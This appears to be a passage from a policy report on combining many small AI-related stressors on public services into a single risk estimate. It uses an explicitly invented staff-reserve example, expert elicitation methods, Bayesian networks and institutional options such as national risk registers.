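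The substitutes would be less precise than a balance sheet. Equity can absorb a loss from any source, but a judge's spare time cannot be used to repair a computer. A single ratio for a whole society would hide this difference, so the result would have to show which services fail, for how long and for whom. A government can also put money into a bank over a weekend, whereas training judges and nurses takes years. SRISK and CoVaR would not help because they are calculated from share prices, which courts do not have.

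The Bank of England's comparison of firms' expectations would transfer more easily. Suppose a court, a hospital and a city council each plan to bring in 15 specialists from the same contractor if their computers fail, and the contractor has 20. Each plan works alone, but any two together would need 30 people. All three plans would pass if each organisation were tested separately. The organisers of a joint exercise could find the conflict just by asking each organisation whom it would call and the contractor how many people it could send.

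Whoever ran a stress test for AI harms would need the authority to request data. Bank regulators can demand data from the firms they supervise, and the Bank of England ran its exercise with three other authorities. Courts, hospitals, councils and software companies answer to different bodies, some in different countries. A first exercise could avoid much of this difficulty by covering one city and the suppliers its public services share.

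## Building a combined estimate

A national assessor could make a first estimate on paper before organising a joint exercise. Suppose a country faces about 200 small AI stressors on its public services, such as waves of machine-drafted benefit appeals, forged medical records and faults in the software that court clerks use. The numbers in this example are invented, so the result is not evidence about any real country, but the example shows how much each step can change the estimate.

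### From a list to a probability

The assessor first chooses the outcome and the period. In this example, the outcome is that public services need more emergency staff time during 2027 than the country can supply. Courts, hospitals and benefits offices share a reserve of staff they can call in for a total of 100,000 hours a year. The assessor measures everything in hours to avoid putting a price on a late hearing or a missed diagnosis. A stressor "occurs" if it forces a service to call on the reserve.

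Government departments then submit a list of 250 stressors. Each has a 2% chance of occurring in the year and needs 12,500 hours of work if it does. On average five occur, and the reserve can cover eight. If the stressors are independent, there is a 6.8% chance that nine or more occur and the reserve runs out. But 50 of the entries repeat a harm that another department had already listed. Without these duplicates, the average is four and the chance of running out is 2.1%, about a third of the first estimate. Both estimates treat the number of stressors that occur as a Poisson count, as the cascade model did.

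Next, the assessor subtracts benefits, counting only those that save the same staff time. For example, software that spots forged records helps cut the work per stressor from 12,500 hours to 10,000, so the reserve can cover ten stressors. The estimate falls to 0.28%, and an assessor who stopped here might screen out the whole problem.

That looks unwise once the stressors are grouped by common cause. Half of them, 100 in all, depend on the same few AI models. The assessor assumes that one year in ten is a bad year, in which a fault in those models gives each of these stressors a 6% chance of occurring. In other years the chance is about 1.6%, which keeps the average at 2%. This is a simple version of the one-factor model, with only two kinds of year. An average of four stressors still occur each year, but the chance that the reserve runs out rises to 1.9%.

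Floods, strikes and winter illness also take 20,000 of the reserve's hours each year, so it can cover only eight AI stressors, and the estimate rises to 5.1%. As in the queue example, the effect of new work depends on how much capacity is left.

Some stressors cause others. For example, a software fault can lead to wrong decisions, which then lead to appeals. If each stressor in the branching model causes an average of 0.1 others, the average number of stressors rises only from 4 to 4.4, but the estimate rises to 8.2%.

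Finally, the assessor starts from an empty reserve and works back to what could have emptied it, as in a reverse stress test. One contractor supplies 30,000 of the reserve's hours, and it schedules its staff with one of the AI models that the stressors depend on. In a bad year the reserve loses those hours, which leaves enough for five stressors and changes the estimate to 11.5%.

| Step | Average number a year | Number the reserve can cover | Chance the reserve runs out |
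|---|---|---|---|
| Original list | 5 | 8 | 6.8% |
| Remove overlaps | 4 | 8 | 2.1% |
| Subtract benefits | 4 | 10 | 0.28% |
| Group by common cause | 4 | 10 | 1.9% |
| Allow for other emergencies | 4 | 8 | 5.1% |
| Add cascades | 4.4 | 8 | 8.2% |
| Work back from failure | 4.4 | 8, or 5 in a bad year | 11.5% |

The size of each change depends on the order of the steps. Cascades added 3.1 percentage points here, but they would have added only 1.1 if the assessor had included them straight after the benefits, when the reserve had more room. The table therefore doesn't show that cascades cause a fixed share of the risk.

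### Which assumption matters most

A single figure of 11.5% would not show how much of the estimate is guesswork. The assessor can show this by changing one assumption at a time and recalculating.

| Assumption | Value used | Range tried | Chance the reserve runs out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance of each stressor | 2% | 1% to 4% | 3% to 45% |
| Reserve hours that other emergencies use | 20,000 | 0 to 40,000 | 7% to 21% |
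| Frequency of bad years | 1 in 10 | Never to 1 in 5 | 5.5% to 18% |
| Further stressors that each one causes | 0.1 | 0 to 0.2 | 9% to 16% |

Errors in the stressors' chances change the estimate more than errors in any other input, provided they affect every stressor. If one stressor had a 4% chance instead of 2%, the average number of stressors would rise only from 4 to 4.02. If the experts had underestimated every stressor's chance by half, the estimate would be 45%. The assessor should therefore worry less about any one entry than about a bias that runs through the whole list, which could arise if the experts all judged AI by last year's models.

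Some assumptions have little effect on the estimate. Suppose each of the 100 dependent stressors had a 10% chance of occurring in a bad year instead of 6%, and a lower chance in other years to keep the average the same. The estimate would still be 11.5%, because the reserve already runs out in 85% of bad years and fewer stressors would occur in the other years.

The estimated chance is about 12%, but it could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 45%, mainly because nobody knows how often the stressors occur. That range may be too narrow, since several assumptions could be wrong in the same direction.

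### Limits when dependence is unknown

An assessor who knows nothing about dependence can still work out how low or high a combined probability could be. If the separate probabilities are p₁, p₂ and so on, then

largest pᵢ ≤ P(at least one occurs) ≤ p₁ + p₂ + ...

with an upper limit of 100%. For 200 risks of 0.1% each, the chance of at least one is between 0.1% and 20%. The lower limit applies if all 200 always occur together, and the upper limit if no two ever occur in the same year. If the risks are independent, the chance is 18%. Independence is therefore close to the worst case here.

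The opposite is true when a system fails only if many stressors occur. In the worked example after the benefits step, an average of four stressors occur each year, and it takes eleven to exhaust the reserve. If exactly four occurred every year, the reserve would never run out. If eleven occurred together in four years out of every eleven, and none in the other seven, the average would still be four, but the reserve would run out in 36% of years. It cannot run out more often than that, because the years with at least eleven stressors would then push the average above four. The annual chance is therefore between 0% and 36%, and the 0.28% for independent stressors is very close to the bottom of that range.

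A recent survey shows the limits of estimating AI risks separately. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham et al., 2026) polled 272 experts about 24 risks over three rounds. After each round, the experts saw the group's anonymous answers and reasons and could revise their own. The panel estimated that if companies and governments carry on as they are, 18 of the risks each have at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030, such as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. The highest estimate was 21.5%, for AI systems with dangerous capabilities.

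Eighteen independent risks of 10% would give an 85% chance of at least one catastrophe, but the survey is compatible with totals from 21.5% to 100%. Saeri and colleagues warn against reading their results as a high chance of at least one catastrophe, because they did not ask for the joint probability and the outcomes are probably correlated. Their categories also overlap. An AI system that helped someone make a biological weapon could count under both "dangerous capabilities" and "weapons and cyberattacks".

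### How accurate are expert estimates?

In a real version of the example, most of the inputs would come from experts, because few of the stressors have useful records. Structured expert elicitation is designed to make such judgements more reliable. For cyberattacks, Murray and colleagues asked each expert for the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value, a best guess, and their confidence that the true value lies between the two extremes. These four questions are meant to reduce overconfidence.

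The Classical Model, which the mathematician Roger Cooke developed in the 1980s, also tests the experts. *Quantifying uncertainty about future antimicrobial resistance* explains that the experts answer both the questions of interest and calibration questions from the same field, whose true answers the organisers know or will soon learn. If experts do well on the calibration questions, their answers to the questions of interest get more weight.

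*Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) analysed 49 studies in which 530 experts answered 580 calibration questions. About three-quarters of the experts stated uncertainties that a statistical test would reject at the usual 5% level. The differences in skill between experts were also too large to be luck. When the researchers shuffled the answers at random among the members of each panel, they rarely found such wide differences.

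How an assessor combines the answers also matters. One study asked 48 experts how many of 11,277 samples of raw ground beef had tested positive for salmonella. The true number was 200, but the average of the experts' median estimates was 533. Combining their full probability distributions and then taking the median gave a number close to 200. Across all the studies, the typical error from averaging medians was 1.46 times the error from combining the distributions with equal weights, and 1.65 times the error from weighting them by the experts' performance.

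*Wisdom/Madness of Crowds and Perils of Point Forecasts* (Cooke, 2026) explains that errors in single-number forecasts have very heavy tails. A few enormous errors can dominate an average, so adding more experts can make it worse. When experts give distributions instead, larger and more diverse panels help.

Cooke invented the method, so independent tests would be more convincing. However, performance weighting also beat equal weighting in 42 of the 49 studies when Cooke and colleagues scored it on questions they had not used to set the weights. The evidence is good for quantities that someone can eventually measure. For public services, it would be easy to find calibration questions, such as how many forged claims an office detected last year or how many hours it lost to its last outage. Calibrating experts on catastrophes would be much harder. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that their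 panellists are specialists in AI risk without a record as forecasters, and that specialists often give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than the best general forecasters do.

### Asking experts how risks interact

Estimating dependence is a different skill from estimating single quantities. An expert who is good at judging how often outages happen may be poor at judging whether outages and fraud occur together. According to Morales Nápoles in *Measuring Experts' performance in assessing dependence*, the usual ways of scoring experts are not sufficient for this skill.

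*Assessing dependence* (Clemen, Fischer and Winkler, 2000) reports two experiments comparing six ways of asking people about dependence. Asking directly for a correlation was the most accurate. According to Werner, Hanea and Morales, asking for a conditional probability, such as the chance of heavy fraud given a major outage, came fourth for accuracy and was among the worst for coherence. Incoherent answers contradict each other. Suppose an expert says that fraud surges in 5% of years, that major outages happen in 20% of years, and that half of the years with an outage also have a fraud surge. Outages and fraud surges would then occur together in 10% of years, twice the 5% the expert gave for all fraud surges.

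This is awkward because cross-impact analysis and Bayesian networks, two of the main methods for combining interacting risks, often rely on conditional probabilities. Correlations between rare events are also hard to judge. In the one-factor model, two rare stressors that shared a powerful cause had a correlation of only about 0.02, which few people could distinguish from zero.

In cross-impact analysis, which Theodore Gordon and Olaf Helmer developed in the 1960s, experts fill in a grid that shows how each event would change the chance of every other. A computer then draws events at random, adjusts the remaining probabilities after each one, and repeats this many times to see which combinations are common. Some versions use scores instead of probabilities, such as −3 to +3, and look for combinations of events that support one another. A grid for 200 stressors would have 39,800 cells, too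 many for any panel to fill in carefully. Grouping the stressors under eight common causes first would reduce that to 56. Researchers seem to have rarely checked cross-impact forecasts against what later happened, so the method is better for finding neglected interactions than for estimating their size.

A Bayesian network is a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects, with a table of conditional probabilities for each effect. In the worked example, arrows would run from "fault in a shared AI model" to the 100 dependent stressors and to the contractor, and from all of these to "reserve runs out". An assessor who learned that the fault had occurred would raise the estimated chance of the reserve running out from 11.5% to 85%. An assessor who knew only that the reserve had run out could also work backwards and infer a 74% chance that the fault had occurred.

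A network's accuracy depends on its arrows and its tables. Linda van der Gaag and colleagues (2002) built one for cancer of the oesophagus from the estimates of two specialists, and it gave the correct stage for 85% of the patients in their test. Doctors can check such a network on many patients, but a country has one set of public services and gets a new result only once a year. Touzet and colleagues also point out that the arrows are a strong assumption that is hard to validate. Large tables are another problem, because an effect with ten yes-or-no causes needs 1,024 probabilities unless the assessor simplifies the table.

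There is little data on AI to fill such a grid or network. The closest is a survey for the World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2026*, which covers 33 global risks, including "adverse outcomes of AI technologies". Each respondent saw ten random risks and, for each one, chose up to five others it was likely to trigger. The World Economic Forum mapped the links from 934 people's answers, leaving out any that fewer than 25% of respondents chose. The map shows which connections come to mind most readily, but it cannot supply a conditional probability, because a link that everyone considers slightly likely gets more votes than one that a few specialists consider almost certain.

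No published study seems to have asked experts how likely one AI risk is to set off another. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) treats capturing such interdependencies as part of a central challenge for risk models, and adds that the proper use and limits of expert elicitation for frontier AI remain underexplored. Websites sometimes offer multipliers for how much one AI risk amplifies another, but an assessor should not use one without knowing who estimated it and how. If this is unknown, it would be better to leave the interaction out of the central estimate and show separately how different multipliers would change the result.

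### Objections to a single total

The most common objection is false precision. Touzet and colleagues, who favour numerical estimates, warn that people give too much weight to exact-looking figures. A minister could quote an estimate of 11.5% in a speech without mentioning its range of 3% to 45%. That is a good reason to publish the range first and round the central figure, but even a wide range can be enough to make a decision.

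Suppose the imaginary country could hire another 50,000 hours of reserve staff from a different supplier at $50 an hour, or $2.5 million a year. The table shows how this would change the estimate.

| Yearly chance of each stressor | Chance of running out now | With 50,000 more hours | Extra staff are worthwhile if running out costs more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3.1% | 0.1% | $85 million |
| 2% | 11.5% | 3.0% | $29 million |
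| 4% | 45% | 14% | $8 million |

A government that expected the failure to cost $200 million should hire the staff in all three cases, so it would not need to know which was right. If it expected a cost of $20 million, the decision would depend on the uncertain number, and it would be worth paying for better data first.

The combined estimate is hard to test by waiting for failures. Ten years without one would happen 29% of the time if the yearly chance were 11.5%, and 74% of the time if it were 3%, so even a quiet decade would be weak evidence. The estimate's parts are easier to test. The model predicts about 4.4 occurrences a year if each stressor has a 2% chance, and 8.9 if each has a 4% chance, so two or three years of complete records would usually show which was closer. That chance affects the estimate more than any other assumption, and it is one of the quickest to check. A drill could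 test whether the contractor's staff turn up when its scheduling software is down.

A long list of lesser harms might also draw attention away from the few that could kill millions, and a model of staff hours would be useless for assessing an engineered pandemic. But it isn't clear that attention is well focused now. When Saeri and colleagues asked experts to choose the three risks that concerned them most, no risk appeared on more than 27% of the lists. A combined estimate can also shorten the list of things to do. In the example, eliminating 20 of the stressors that have no shared cause would reduce the estimate from 11.5% to about 10%, whereas making sure that one contractor could work without its AI scheduler would reduce it to 8.2%.

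The objection about relabelling is harder to answer. As AI becomes part of most software, someone could call almost any fraud, outage or backlog an AI harm, and the total would grow even if nothing else had changed. In *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a survey of experts and highly accurate forecasters, some participants could hardly imagine a route to catastrophe that didn't involve AI, while others considered the main routes without AI to be substantial risks of their own. Relabelling can also shrink a total. The World Economic Forum's respondents ranked AI 30th of 33 risks over two years and fifth over ten. The low short-term ranking may partly reflect people counting AI's effects under disinformation or armed conflict.

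The assessor can address some of this by counting only the work that would not exist without AI. If fraud takes 30,000 hours and would have taken 26,000 without AI, the AI stressor is 4,000 hours. The second figure is hard to estimate, as the dispute over court filings showed, but evidence can help resolve disagreements about it. The assessor can also split some entries and check whether the total changes. If a department divides a stressor with a 2% chance into two with a 1% chance each, the average stays the same. If every department split its stressors but left each half at 2% and 10,000 hours, the relabelling alone would raise the estimate from 11.5% to 45%.

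### Margins, caps and spare capacity

A government could avoid most of this arithmetic by adopting a rule that does not need a total probability, such as a safety margin. The rule might require the expected load from AI stressors to stay below half of the hours available for them. In the example, the load is about 44,000 hours out of 80,000, or 56%, so the government would have a warning without estimating dependence. Wisakanto and colleagues similarly recommend an ample buffer for unforeseen dangers. But someone has to choose the size of the margin, and an average can hide bad years, when the expected load is about 89,000 hours and only 50,000 are available.

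A cap on total exposure deals with that problem more directly. Insurers limit how much they could lose to one earthquake, and a government could similarly limit how many essential services rely on one AI supplier. It would need to know which suppliers each service uses, but not how likely a supplier is to fail. If a cap removed the common cause completely, the estimate in the example would fall to 5.5%. A real cap would achieve less, because models from different suppliers can make the same mistakes. It might also force some services to use a worse product.

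Investing in resilience helps even against causes that nobody listed. The extra 50,000 hours would help whether the reserve was short because of AI, a flood or an influenza outbreak, and they reduced the estimate under every assumption in the table above. So extra capacity is probably the best first response when the total is very uncertain. But it costs money every year, and people trained for one kind of emergency may be little use in another.

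These options require less information than estimating a total, but none of them shows how much protection is enough. A rough total is most useful for comparing them. In the example, the extra staff would lower the risk to 3%, the cap would lower it to 5.5%, and repairing the contractor's scheduling would lower it to 8.2%. If the scheduling repair cost almost nothing, the government should make it first and recalculate before buying anything else.

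### Who could do the adding

No AI developer could produce the estimate in the example. A developer may know how often its model fails, but it does not know how many spare hours a benefits office has or what its competitors' customers are doing. Each public service knows its own workload but often knows little about which models its suppliers use. The contractor in the example might not have known that its scheduling software shared a model with the courts.

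Touzet and colleagues describe one possible division of labour, in which regulators require developers to model their risks, independent experts audit the results, and regulators compare them with limits set in advance. That would improve the estimates for individual models. But adding the estimates together would still leave out how much spare capacity there is in the services that have to deal with the harms, and would count a harm more than once if several developers included it.

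National risk registers are a better starting point because governments already use them to compare very different dangers. The United Kingdom's register plots risks such as pandemics and cyberattacks on one grid by likelihood and impact. The office that compiles it can consult every department and has experience asking experts for rough estimates. But a grid presents each risk separately, so it doesn't show whether two moderately likely risks would exhaust the same staff.

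To support a combined estimate, a register would need three more columns: what each risk depends on, which staff or equipment would respond to it, and how many hours they would need. It would also need to assess every risk over the same period. The British register has assessed malicious risks over two years and others over five, so an assessor would have to convert both to yearly probabilities before adding them. If a risk is constant from year to year, a 10% chance over five years is about 2.1% a year.

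Some of the discussion could take place in workshops. *Polycrisis exploration workshop* (2025), a guide from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, sets out three activities for groups considering risks, disasters and combined crises. A workshop like this suits the step of working back from failure, because the people who know about a shared contractor may work in different departments and never have discussed it. It would not replace calibrated estimates, since one persuasive participant can sway the whole group.

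The body that combines the estimates would need legal power to ask suppliers which models they use. It would also need some independence from the ministers whose services it assesses, because a government has a reason to prefer a low figure just before an election. The body could publish its method, ranges and past errors but keep the detailed map of dependencies secret, since an attacker could use the map to choose which contractor to disable. An outside auditor with access to the map could check that the published figures follow from it.

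National totals would still leave out risks that countries share. If twenty countries rely on the same few models, a fault could use up all their reserves in the same week, when each hoped to borrow staff from its neighbours. Countries could partly account for these risks without exchanging their full registers by telling each other which AI suppliers their essential services depend on and how much foreign help their emergency plans assume.
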